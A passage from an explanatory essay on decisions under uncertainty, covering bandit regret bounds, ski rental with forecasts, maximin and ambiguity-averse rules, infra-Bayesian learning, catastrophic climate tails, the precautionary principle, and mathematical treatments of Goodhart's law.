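Zimmert and Seldin attribute a factor of two in the regret bound for random losses to this protection against an adversary. As the gaps shrink, the bound approaches twice the lowest regret that any reliable algorithm can achieve in the long run. With gaps of 0.1, the proven bound is more than twice that minimum, because another term makes up most of the 5,400. In their simulations with random losses, however, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a leading method for that setting, and much better than the other algorithms they tried.

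They also tested a case where one option is always better than the others by the same margin, but all the losses rise and fall together in longer and longer phases. Thompson sampling and UCB1, another standard method for random losses, had regret that grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while Tsallis-INF was nearly unaffected. Losses can shift together like this without an adversary. For example, a website's readers may click less on every headline at weekends, and a method that compares one headline's weekday average with another's weekend average can settle on the wrong one. Protection against an adversary therefore also helps with ordinary changes of this kind.

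The guarantee compares the algorithm with the option that is best on average, not the one that turns out best in hindsight. Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the best possible regret for random losses cannot also have the best expected regret against an adaptive adversary when that regret is measured by the stricter hindsight standard. The logarithmic bound also assumes that only one option is best, although the simulations suggest that this assumption is unnecessary. Lee and Orabona (2025) keep it in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, which gives a much shorter proof but larger constants.

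### Renting or buying skis

Algorithms with predictions use a forecast but limit the damage if it is wrong. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. If she knew, she would pay the smaller of 100 and the number of days. Without a forecast, her best deterministic plan is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case, the season lasts 100 days or more and she pays 199 instead of 100, a ratio of 1.99.

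Suppose she completely trusts a forecast of the season's length, buying on the first day if it is 100 days or more and renting throughout if it is less. She pays the minimum if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 60 days and the season lasts 1,000, she pays ten times the minimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that flipping a coin between trusting the forecast and ignoring it doesn't solve this, because half of an unlimited ratio is still unlimited.

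In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) make the day of purchase depend on the forecast. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least 100 days, she buys on day 100λ, and otherwise on day 100/λ, with either number rounded up. She then pays at most 1 + λ times the minimum if the forecast is right (the rule's consistency) and at most 1 + 1/λ times the minimum however wrong it is (its robustness).

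With λ = 1/2 she buys on day 50 or day 200, and the guarantees are 1.5 against an adversary who must choose a season that matches the forecast and 3 against one who can choose any season. Wei and Zhang proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) that when skis are expensive relative to a day's rent, no deterministic rule can improve one guarantee without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random improves both. With λ = 1/2, the randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues guarantees expected ratios of 1.27 and 2.61, provided the length of the season doesn't depend on her random choice.

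That optimality result covers only the worst forecast. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, looked at each forecast separately and found that the deterministic rule is often wasteful:

| Forecast | Rule | Buy on day | Ratio if the forecast is right | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Kumar and colleagues | 200 | 1 | 2.99 |
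| 60 days | Li and colleagues | 100 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 110 days | Kumar and colleagues | 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 110 days | Li and colleagues | 111 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 300 days | Both | 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |

After a forecast of 60 days, waiting until day 200 to buy has no advantage over buying on day 100. The older rule's overall guarantee doesn't reflect this because its worst ratio, about 3, comes from long forecasts. Li and colleagues also tested their rules on records of idle computer equipment, where keeping a device running is like renting and shutting it down is like buying. Their rules beat the earlier ones for most forecasts.

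Neither ratio in the row for 110 days shows how much one extra day can add to the skier's bill. If the season lasts 111 days instead of 110, the skier buys on the last day and pays 210 instead of 110. Zhao and colleagues describe this brittleness as a general problem, since a method with the best pair of guarantees for perfect and terrible forecasts can still do badly when the forecast is slightly wrong. Li and colleagues designed an error-tolerant version of their method for a related problem, in which a seller must accept one of a series of prices. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) instead uses a forecast that gives a probability for each possible season length, and keeps a worst-case guarantee.

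None of these theorems gives the right value of λ, which depends on how good the forecasts are. If a long forecast is right, buying on day 50 saves the skier 50 compared with buying on day 100. If it is wrong, the worst case is a season that ends on day 50, when she pays 149 instead of 50. Buying early therefore saves money on average if long forecasts are right at least two times in three, even if every wrong one leads to that worst case. She can estimate how often they are right from past forecasts. Zhao and colleagues note, however, that the guarantees usually leave out the cost of producing and updating forecasts.

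## Is it rational to choose by the worst case?

A skier who has kept years of forecasts can count how often they were right. Many important choices have no such record, and some arise only once. Since the 1940s, decision theorists have disagreed about how a rational person should make such choices, and whether it can make sense to judge each option only by its worst outcome.

### Three rules for choosing a crop

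Suppose a farmer must plant one crop before knowing whether the season will be dry or wet. The table gives profits in thousands of dollars, and the last column is based on a 70% chance of a wet season.

| Crop | Dry | Wet | Worst profit | Largest regret | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Maize | 20 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 55 |
| Rice | −10 | 100 | −10 | 40 | 67 |

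Under Wald's maximin rule, which is the minimax rule stated for gains, the farmer plants millet because its worst profit is the highest. Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 that people should minimise their largest regret instead. Regret here is the gap between a crop's profit and that of the best crop for the same weather. By this rule maize comes first and millet last, because a farmer who planted millet would miss out on 70 in a wet season. A farmer who maximises expected utility and values every extra dollar equally plants rice.

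The third answer changes with the probability. Rice has the highest average if the chance of a wet season is above 50%, maize if it is between 20% and 50%, and millet if it is below 20%. Choosing by the worst case implies a belief here, as it did with methods A and B at the start. In this case, the belief is that wet seasons are rare.

Minimax regret avoids that extreme but has another weakness, because adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose the farmer could also plant cotton, which loses 50 in a dry season and earns 150 in a wet one. The largest regrets are then 120 for millet, 80 for maize, 50 for rice and 80 for cotton. The farmer now switches from maize to rice, even though the only change is the option of planting cotton, which the farmer doesn't take. Herman Chernoff raised this kind of objection in 1954. Under the other two rules, a new crop can rank first but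 cannot change the order of the old ones.

### The job in Chicago

In the best-known attack on maximin, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome in Chicago is death, so under maximin the person must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

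If the person rates death at 0, the New York job at 90 and the Chicago job at 100, expected utility favours Chicago whenever the chance of a crash is below 10%. If that chance is one in ten million, the risk of the flight lowers expected utility by a hundred-thousandth of a unit, while the better job adds ten. Harsanyi objects more generally that maximin makes behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies", no matter how small their probability.

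His example explicitly assumes that nobody who stays in New York will die of anything else in the near future. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident on the way to the New York office, death is the worst outcome for both jobs, and maximin no longer favours either. The advice therefore depends on which remote possibilities someone lists, which counts against the rule.

Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Rawls argued that they would use maximin, and would therefore judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. But he did not recommend the rule for everyday life. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) holds that it is plausible when the chooser has no reliable basis for probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum,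 and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

Only the last of these conditions holds for the Chicago job. Airlines have long safety records, and the New Yorker badly wants the better job. Rawls can therefore agree that flying is rational, so the example doesn't refute him.

Harsanyi also argued that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when expected utility would recommend the same thing or something almost as good. This holds in the job example for Rawls's last two conditions. If the Chicago job is worth only 91, so that there is little to gain, expected utility also favours New York unless the chance of a crash is below about 1.1%. Maximin can therefore change the decision only through the first condition, when someone cannot say whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10%. Harsanyi thought that a rational person would always have some probabilities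 to work with, which in Rawls's thought experiment meant an equal chance of being anyone.

Harsanyi also thought maximin failed as a principle of justice. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. He argued that maximin would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. This is less clear than he suggests. If we measure outcomes by time left to live, the worst outcome is the same either way, because one patient dies now. The tie-breaking version that Rawls favoured then compares the next worst-off person, so the otherwise healthy patient gets the drug.

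### Ellsberg's urns

Savage showed that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single prior. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow these axioms nor wish to.

In one version, two urns hold 100 balls each, each ball either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the person betting isn't told the mix in urn B. They win $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than urn B.

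No single prior fits these choices. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that the chance of drawing black from B is below one half, and preferring red from A to red from B implies the same about red. But the two chances must add up to 1.

Not everyone chooses this way. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve ran experiments with an urn of 10 red balls and 20 that were black or white in unknown proportions. The assumption that subjects treated black and white as equally likely predicted their choices best, and dislike of the unknown odds was only a secondary effect. Even if most people did choose this way, that would not make it rational. A defender of Ellsberg's subjects needs a rule that explains their choices and has acceptable consequences in other cases.

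### The lowest average over a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed such a rule. Someone who knows too little to settle on one prior uses a credal set C, and gives each option f the score

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ]

where u is utility. The person then chooses the option with the highest score. This is the hybrid score from the beginning, applied to gains.

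Suppose someone thinks urn B has between 30 and 70 black balls, and their utility equals dollars won. A bet on black from B scores 30, because the least favourable mix has 30 black balls. A bet on red from B also scores 30, because its least favourable mix has 70 black balls. Either bet on urn A scores 50. The rule fits Ellsberg's choices because it can use a different prior for each bet.

For the farmer, all the priors in the set can be summed up by a range for the chance of a wet season:

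| Chance of a wet season | Millet | Maize | Rice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 30 | 25 | 1 | Millet |
| 40% to 80% | 30 | 40 | 34 | Maize |
| 60% to 80% | 30 | 50 | 56 | Rice |

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this rule, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors, exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: preferences must be complete and transitive, they must not jump abruptly as odds change, and an option at least as good in every state of the world must be at least as good overall. With a sixth axiom, that the person isn't indifferent between all options, the preferences determine the set of priors uniquely.

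The other two axioms concern mixtures. In the ordinary theory, someone indifferent between f and g must remain indifferent when a coin flip might replace either one with a third option h. Suppose f is a bet on black from urn B, and g and h are both bets on red from the same urn. Mixing f with h gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and scores 50. Mixing g with h is still a bet on red, and scores 30. The ordinary axiom therefore rules out any preference for hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this indifference only when h is a sure thing, such as $20, which cannot hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

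Howard Raiffa had used the same mixture against Ellsberg in 1961. Anyone can flip a coin to decide which colour to bet on, so urn B also offers a 50% chance and there is no reason to prefer urn A. This works only for people who judge the whole plan before the coin lands and then stick to it. After the coin lands, they hold an ordinary bet on one colour from urn B, which scores 30 again, and they would pay to exchange it for a bet on urn A.

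### Charging the adversary for departures

Instead of a credal set with a hard edge, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a softer limit, taken from the engineering theory of robust control. The decision maker starts from a reference model P. An imagined adversary may replace it with any other distribution Q, but has to pay for the difference:

score(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[ u(f) ] + θ × D(Q‖P) }

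D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, Σ Q(s) ln( Q(s)/P(s) ) over all states s, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q diverges from P. The adversary chooses Q to minimize the score, so a larger θ keeps Q closer to P. The most damaging Q multiplies each probability P(s) by e^(−u(f(s))/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability toward the states in which f does badly. With this Q, the score simplifies to −θ ln E_P[ e^(−u(f)/θ) ].

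With a reference chance of 70% for a wet season, the farmer's crops score as follows:

| θ | Millet | Maize | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| 50 | 30 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 30 | 26.0 | −4.0 |

When θ is large, the farmer nearly maximises expected utility and plants rice, but when it is small, the farmer nearly follows maximin and plants millet. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues show in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004) how such games relate to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If we replace the charge with a fixed limit on relative entropy, the adversary chooses from a credal set centred on the reference model.

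In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) choose θ by calculating how often a statistical test on the available data would fail to distinguish the reference model from the worst-case model for a given θ. Fear of the worst-case model is reasonable if the test would often fail. If it would almost never fail, the data would already have exposed the worst-case model, and θ is too small.

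At θ = 50 the farmer plants maize, and the adversary lowers the chance of a wet season from 70% to 46%. With 20 years of weather records, the best test would confuse the two rates about 13% of the time, so the farmer can't rule out the lower one with much confidence. For rice at the same θ, the adversary lowers the chance to 21%, and the best test would confuse that rate with the original less than 1% of the time. The same θ therefore produces a plausible adversary for maize and a very implausible one for rice.

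For a quantity that varies continuously, such as economic growth, Anderson and colleagues derive a bound on the test's average error. If the worst-case model lowers average growth by g standard deviations of a year's random variation, the bound after N years is

average error ≤ ½ e^(−N g²/8)

After a century, this is 30% for g = 0.2 but only 0.6% for g = 0.6. In their theory of asset prices, g also adds directly to the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. They can therefore estimate how much of the high return on shares could come from investors' reasonable fear that their model is wrong.

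Statistics does not determine how large the error has to be, so choosing it requires some judgement. The test also covers only departures that would have shown up in the past. For example, a farmer cannot use records from a stable climate to detect or rule out a change that begins next year.

### How large should the set be?

The farmer's choice under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule went from millet to maize to rice as the range of probabilities narrowed. A critic can object that the choice of range decides the answer, and that the rule only hides a guess that someone using a single prior makes openly. A defender can reply that using a single prior has the same problem in a worse form. The expected-utility choice also switches at 20% and 50%, and someone who picks one number gets no warning that a slightly different number would change the decision.

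The rule ignores most of the set, which is harder to defend. All the crops do at least as well in wet seasons as in dry ones, so a range of 40% to 41% gives the same scores as a range of 40% to 99%. Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 weighing the best average as well as the worst. With equal weights and a range of 40% to 80%, maize scores 50 and rice scores 56, so the farmer plants rice. But this method requires a number for how optimistic to be, and there is no evidence from which to estimate it.

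The range should at least respond to evidence, and applying Bayes's rule to each prior separately doesn't always make it do so. Suppose each prior in the set fixes one rate of wet seasons between 10% and 90%. After seven wet seasons out of ten, all these priors are still in the set, although the data are about 30,000 times less likely under a rate of 10% than under a rate of 70%. Maximum-likelihood updating, by contrast, keeps only 70%. Kovach (2021) analyses a compromise in which a person first discards the priors below a likelihood threshold and then updates the rest. If the farmer keeps every rate under which the data are at least a tenth as likely as under 70%, the range narrows to between 37% and 90%, and the farmer's choice changes from millet to maize.

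### Broken plans and unwanted information

Updating causes a deeper problem, because a plan that looks best in advance can stop looking best once it is under way. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), written by Alexander Appel under a pseudonym and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, gives an example. Someone sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". They don't know which of two sets of payoffs applies, and have no probabilities for them:

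| Coin | Statement | Payoff in "copy" | Payoff in "reverse heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

Before the coin lands, the plan with the best worst-case average, if no further coin flips are used, is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. It averages 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so its worst average is 0.5. Saying what the coin shows averages 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so its worst average is 0.25.

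Now the coin lands heads. Both cases made this equally likely, so ordinary updating changes nothing about them. Either statement could earn 0 or 1, so the person is indifferent between them. If someone offers the person a cent to say "heads", the person will take it and abandon a plan with twice the guaranteed value.

Choosing by the worst case can also make people avoid free information. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $40 and pays $100 for heads, so the expected gain is $10. Before the person decides, a friend who has seen the coin and a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn B offers to say whether they "match", meaning heads with black or tails with red. If they match, the chance of heads equals the share of black balls. If they don't, it equals the share of red balls. Both shares are somewhere between 30% and 70%, so the worst expected result is a loss of $10 either way, and the person would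 turn down the bet whatever the friend said. Someone who foresees this would pay up to $10 not to hear the answer. Theorists call the widening from exactly 50% to a range of 30% to 70% dilation. An expected-utility maximiser would have no reason to refuse the information, because free information never lowers that person's expected utility.

In a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the objection from dilation. One reply is that the damage comes from deciding again after hearing the news. The plan "take the bet whatever my friend says" has an expected gain of $10 for every possible mix of balls, so someone who keeps to it loses nothing by listening. The same is true of always saying "tails".

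Kosoy and Appel build this commitment to the plan into their update rule. When an observation rules out part of the future, they keep the value the plan would have received there. In the coin example, the tails branch contributes 0.5 to the average in "copy" and 0.25 in "reverse heads". After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first case and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second, so its worst value is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so its worst value is 0.5, and the original plan still looks best. In symbols, each item in the set is a pair (λμ, b) that gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ[f] + b, where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor, and b is the value from branches that did not happen.

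The drawback is that people must let their choices depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Some philosophers find that hard to accept, but people who ignore what would have happened have to put up with broken plans or unwanted information instead.

### Learning part of the truth

This way of updating is the core of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of how an agent could learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. A standard Bayesian learner has guarantees if one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete model of it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a credal set that specifies some facts, such as that every other digit in a sequence is 0, and leaves the rest open. The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and it can still have an ordinary prior over hypotheses.

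Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects quite well, while people's behaviour fits only a set of distributions and may change in response to the robot. In each round the agent chooses an action a. A hypothesis M gives a set M(a) of possible distributions over results, and the environment may pick any of them, depending on everything that has happened so far. Over T rounds,

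regret = T × max over a of min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward] − expected total reward

taken for the worst environment that fits M. The benchmark is the best reward that M guarantees, and not the best action in hindsight as in earlier sections. Appel and Kosoy cite a result that, for some problems of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of each task.

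The weaker benchmark does not make the agent overly cautious, because several hypotheses can be true at once and some are more informative than others. If one true hypothesis guarantees 0.4 per round and another guarantees 0.6, an agent with low regret under both must earn close to 0.6.

Their algorithm runs an imaginary betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor, along with one pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. The market's odds are the agent's forecasts, set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds stayed inaccurate, a true hypothesis would keep winning money. No bettor can hold more than the fixed total, so the forecasts cannot stay inaccurate for long.

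With this method they improved two earlier results. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had studied choices among options that each have an unknown credal set. For hypotheses described by Z numbers, the earlier regret bound grew as Z²√T, and the new one grows as Z√T, ignoring logarithms and other factors that did not change. For tasks with H steps, S situations and A actions, the new bound is about

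H √(S³AT)

where T is now the number of times the agent attempts the task. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better in the long run. But if we put both on the same scale of rewards and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about S⁷A attempts. With ten situations and four actions, that is 40 million. The algorithm is also too slow to use on large problems, and whether a fast one can achieve √T is an open question.

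*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) covers a related problem in which a learner can name several possible labels for each example. Kosoy proves that for any hypothesis class, the number of mistakes over N examples stays bounded, grows as √N or grows as N, up to logarithmic factors.

The first working agent of this kind appeared in May 2026. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested it on a choice between two slot machines, one paying 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance, apparently 1%, of costing the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability of being in a risky world, which the infra-Bayesian agent did not have.

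| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but about a hundred times worse than one with a good prior in mostly safe worlds. The experiment doesn't show that the infra-Bayesian agent beats a sensible Bayesian. If q is the probability of a risky world, the better-paying machine is worth 0.7 − 10q per play on average, against 0.3 for the other. Any Bayesian who starts with q above 4% will therefore also avoid the better-paying machine, once it is clear which machine is which. A Bayesian with an even prior would probably have matched the infra-Bayesian agent, but Aryal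 and colleagues report only priors of 1% and 99%.

### When an unlikely disaster dominates the average

Harsanyi objected that maximin can let a tiny chance of disaster determine the whole decision. Expected utility has the same problem if losses can grow without limit. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this could happen with climate change. He called the result the dismal theorem.

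The argument starts with uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose future consumption, as a share of today's, is e^(−x), and x follows a bell curve whose standard deviation we have to estimate from n observations. A Bayesian averages over the possible standard deviations, which gives x a heavy-tailed distribution. The probability of an extreme x falls roughly as x^(−n), whereas with a known standard deviation it would fall much faster than exponentially.

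A common utility function in climate economics sets utility at −1/consumption, so the loss grows as e^x. With ten observations, going from x = 10 to x = 20 makes the outcome about 1,000 times less likely but the loss 22,000 times greater. This gap keeps widening as x increases, so the expected loss is infinite. With more data, the loss starts to grow faster than the probability falls only at a larger x, but the expected loss is still infinite because an exponential eventually overtakes any fixed power.

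Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only if the uncertainty has a heavy tail and people's preferences make losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The example supports him. With ten observations, the loss starts to outpace the falling probability only when consumption is below about 1/22,000 of today's, which nobody could survive. With 1,000 observations, the threshold is about 10^(−434) of today's consumption. The infinity comes from a part of the model that doesn't describe anything real, as with the adversary who needed mangoes measured to 30 decimal places.

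Putting a floor under consumption makes the expected loss finite, but the size of the loss then depends on the floor. Suppose today's consumption has a utility of −1. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling to it adds about 0.1 to the expected loss. If the floor is 0.01%, the same chance adds about 10. Weitzman accepted that some floor was necessary, and much of his point was that the expected loss is so sensitive to it. Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when they decide on climate policy.

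Extreme outcomes can therefore deserve most of the weight in a decision even without a worst-case rule, if they are bad enough given their probability. An economist can check whether they do by raising or lowering the floor and seeing whether the recommended policy changes.

### A worst case on both sides

Regulators who worry about such outcomes often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires them to restrict an activity even without proof that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

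Suppose approving a new drug could, at worst, kill 10,000 people through an unknown side effect, and blocking it could, at worst, leave 9,000 patients to die of the disease. The strong principle forbids both choices. Maximin favors blocking the drug, and would do so even if the side effect had a one-in-a-million chance and the 9,000 deaths were almost certain.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under any of four conditions. Under three of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also justify avoiding the worst case: the worst outcome is fairly likely, it is unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still large, or the distribution has a heavy tail. Harsanyi's point applies here too, since officials who can estimate expected costs don't need maximin to justify that choice. The fourth condition is that nobody can assign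 probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, still calls his conclusion about such cases a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

Officials are rarely that ignorant, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule lets them use what they do know. If they know only that the drug's side effect has at most a 1% chance, approving the drug would cause at most 100 expected deaths. Blocking it could lead to up to 9,000, so they can approve it without an exact probability for either outcome.

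## When does optimisation itself produce the extreme case?

The drug in that example has the same chance of a hidden side effect however its makers found it. But the way people search often changes the odds. If a company tests one compound and gets a good result, the result is decent evidence that the compound works. If it tests 100,000 compounds and keeps the one with the best result, that result probably owes more to luck or to a fault in the test. The search has picked out an unusual case, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

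This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, or stand-in, for the thing one cares about.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

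*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, including regressional and extremal Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise it. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone will miss many of the best players (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design speed, so the usual relationship between its readings and storm damage fails in a hurricane.

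Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

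Only the adversarial kind needs an opponent, and a strong enough search can produce the extremal kind by itself. Suppose the true gain from x units of fertiliser is x − x²/40, and farmers have only ever used up to four units. Over that range the gain is close to x, so a straight line fits their records to within about 10%, and the records contain almost no sign of what happens at higher doses. A planner who maximises the straight line will use as much fertiliser as possible. The true gain peaks at 10 with 20 units and falls to zero at 40, and at 60 there is a loss of 30. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

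### What is a high score worth?

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose a plant breeder tests wheat varieties in small plots and scores each one by its yield relative to the average. The score M is the sum of the variety's true value V and an error X from soil and weather. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances a and b.

A variety of value v scores exactly m if its error is m − v. The probability density of this combination is proportional to

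exp( −v²/(2a) − (m − v)²/(2b) )

It is highest when v/a = (m − v)/b, which gives v = m × a/(a + b). As a function of v the expression is itself a bell curve, so its peak is also its average:

E[V | M = m] = m × a / (a + b)

If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any score is luck on average. Among 1,000 varieties, the best score will be around 4.6, and the winner's true value around 2.3. Among a million, the figures are 6.9 and 3.4. With perfect measurements, the breeder would have picked winners with true values of around 3.2 and 4.9, so the errors reduce the possible gain by 29% in both cases. The breeder should expect every winner's true value to fall short of its score, but testing more varieties still helps.

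The correlation between score and value among the winners can make a useful test look useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that in this case, which they call benign, the correlation falls towards zero as the threshold rises, even though the average value keeps growing. Among varieties that score above 10, the correlation is about 0.14, but the average value is above 5.

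They also drop the assumption that value and error are independent. If the two have covariance c and are jointly normal, the expected value at a score of m becomes

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This falls as the score rises only if a + c is negative. In that case, score and value are also negatively correlated among ordinary varieties, so nobody would have chosen that score as a proxy. In a jointly normal model, then, a proxy that works on ordinary cases also works at the extreme. The model is therefore poorly suited to studying extremal failures, because its assumptions rule them out.

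### When a few errors are enormous

Now suppose one record in 1,000 contains a copying mistake. In those records, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, which is a heavy tail. The other records are as before. The table shows the average true value of all varieties that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Average value, no copying mistakes | Average value, mistakes in 1 record in 1,000 |
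|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The mistakes hardly matter up to a threshold of 4. Beyond that, the breeder gets worse varieties by being more selective, and eventually does no better than picking one at random.

Without copying mistakes, only about one variety in 1.3 trillion scores above 10. The most likely way to reach 10 is a value of 5 and an error of 5, because each further step along a bell curve lowers the probability by a larger factor than the one before. A copying mistake of 10 or more affects one record in 100,000, whether or not the variety is good. Almost every score above 10 therefore comes from a copying mistake in the record of an ordinary variety.

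Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked out when this happens in general, and published the result with a third researcher as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite mean, and they model optimisation as keeping only options whose score is at least t. They prove two theorems about what happens as t grows:

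- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options grows without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and the tail of value is lighter by more than a factor of t, the average value returns to what it was before selection.

They call the second outcome catastrophic, although it is only as bad as choosing at random. With independent errors, the result can't be worse than random on average, because a higher value never makes an option less likely to pass the threshold.

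If value and error both have heavy tails, the one with the heavier tail dominates the extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when value follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error's, selection makes the proxy a better guide to value. For example, if a few manuscripts are truly worth thousands of times as much as the rest, most of the extreme scores may belong to them.

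El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn against selecting a smaller share than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from a case where value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law. When value and error both follow power laws, harm appears in their simulation only when the selected share falls to about one in four million, although the same rule would have set the limit at one in 256. The rule is therefore a warning about one kind of error, not a general safety margin.

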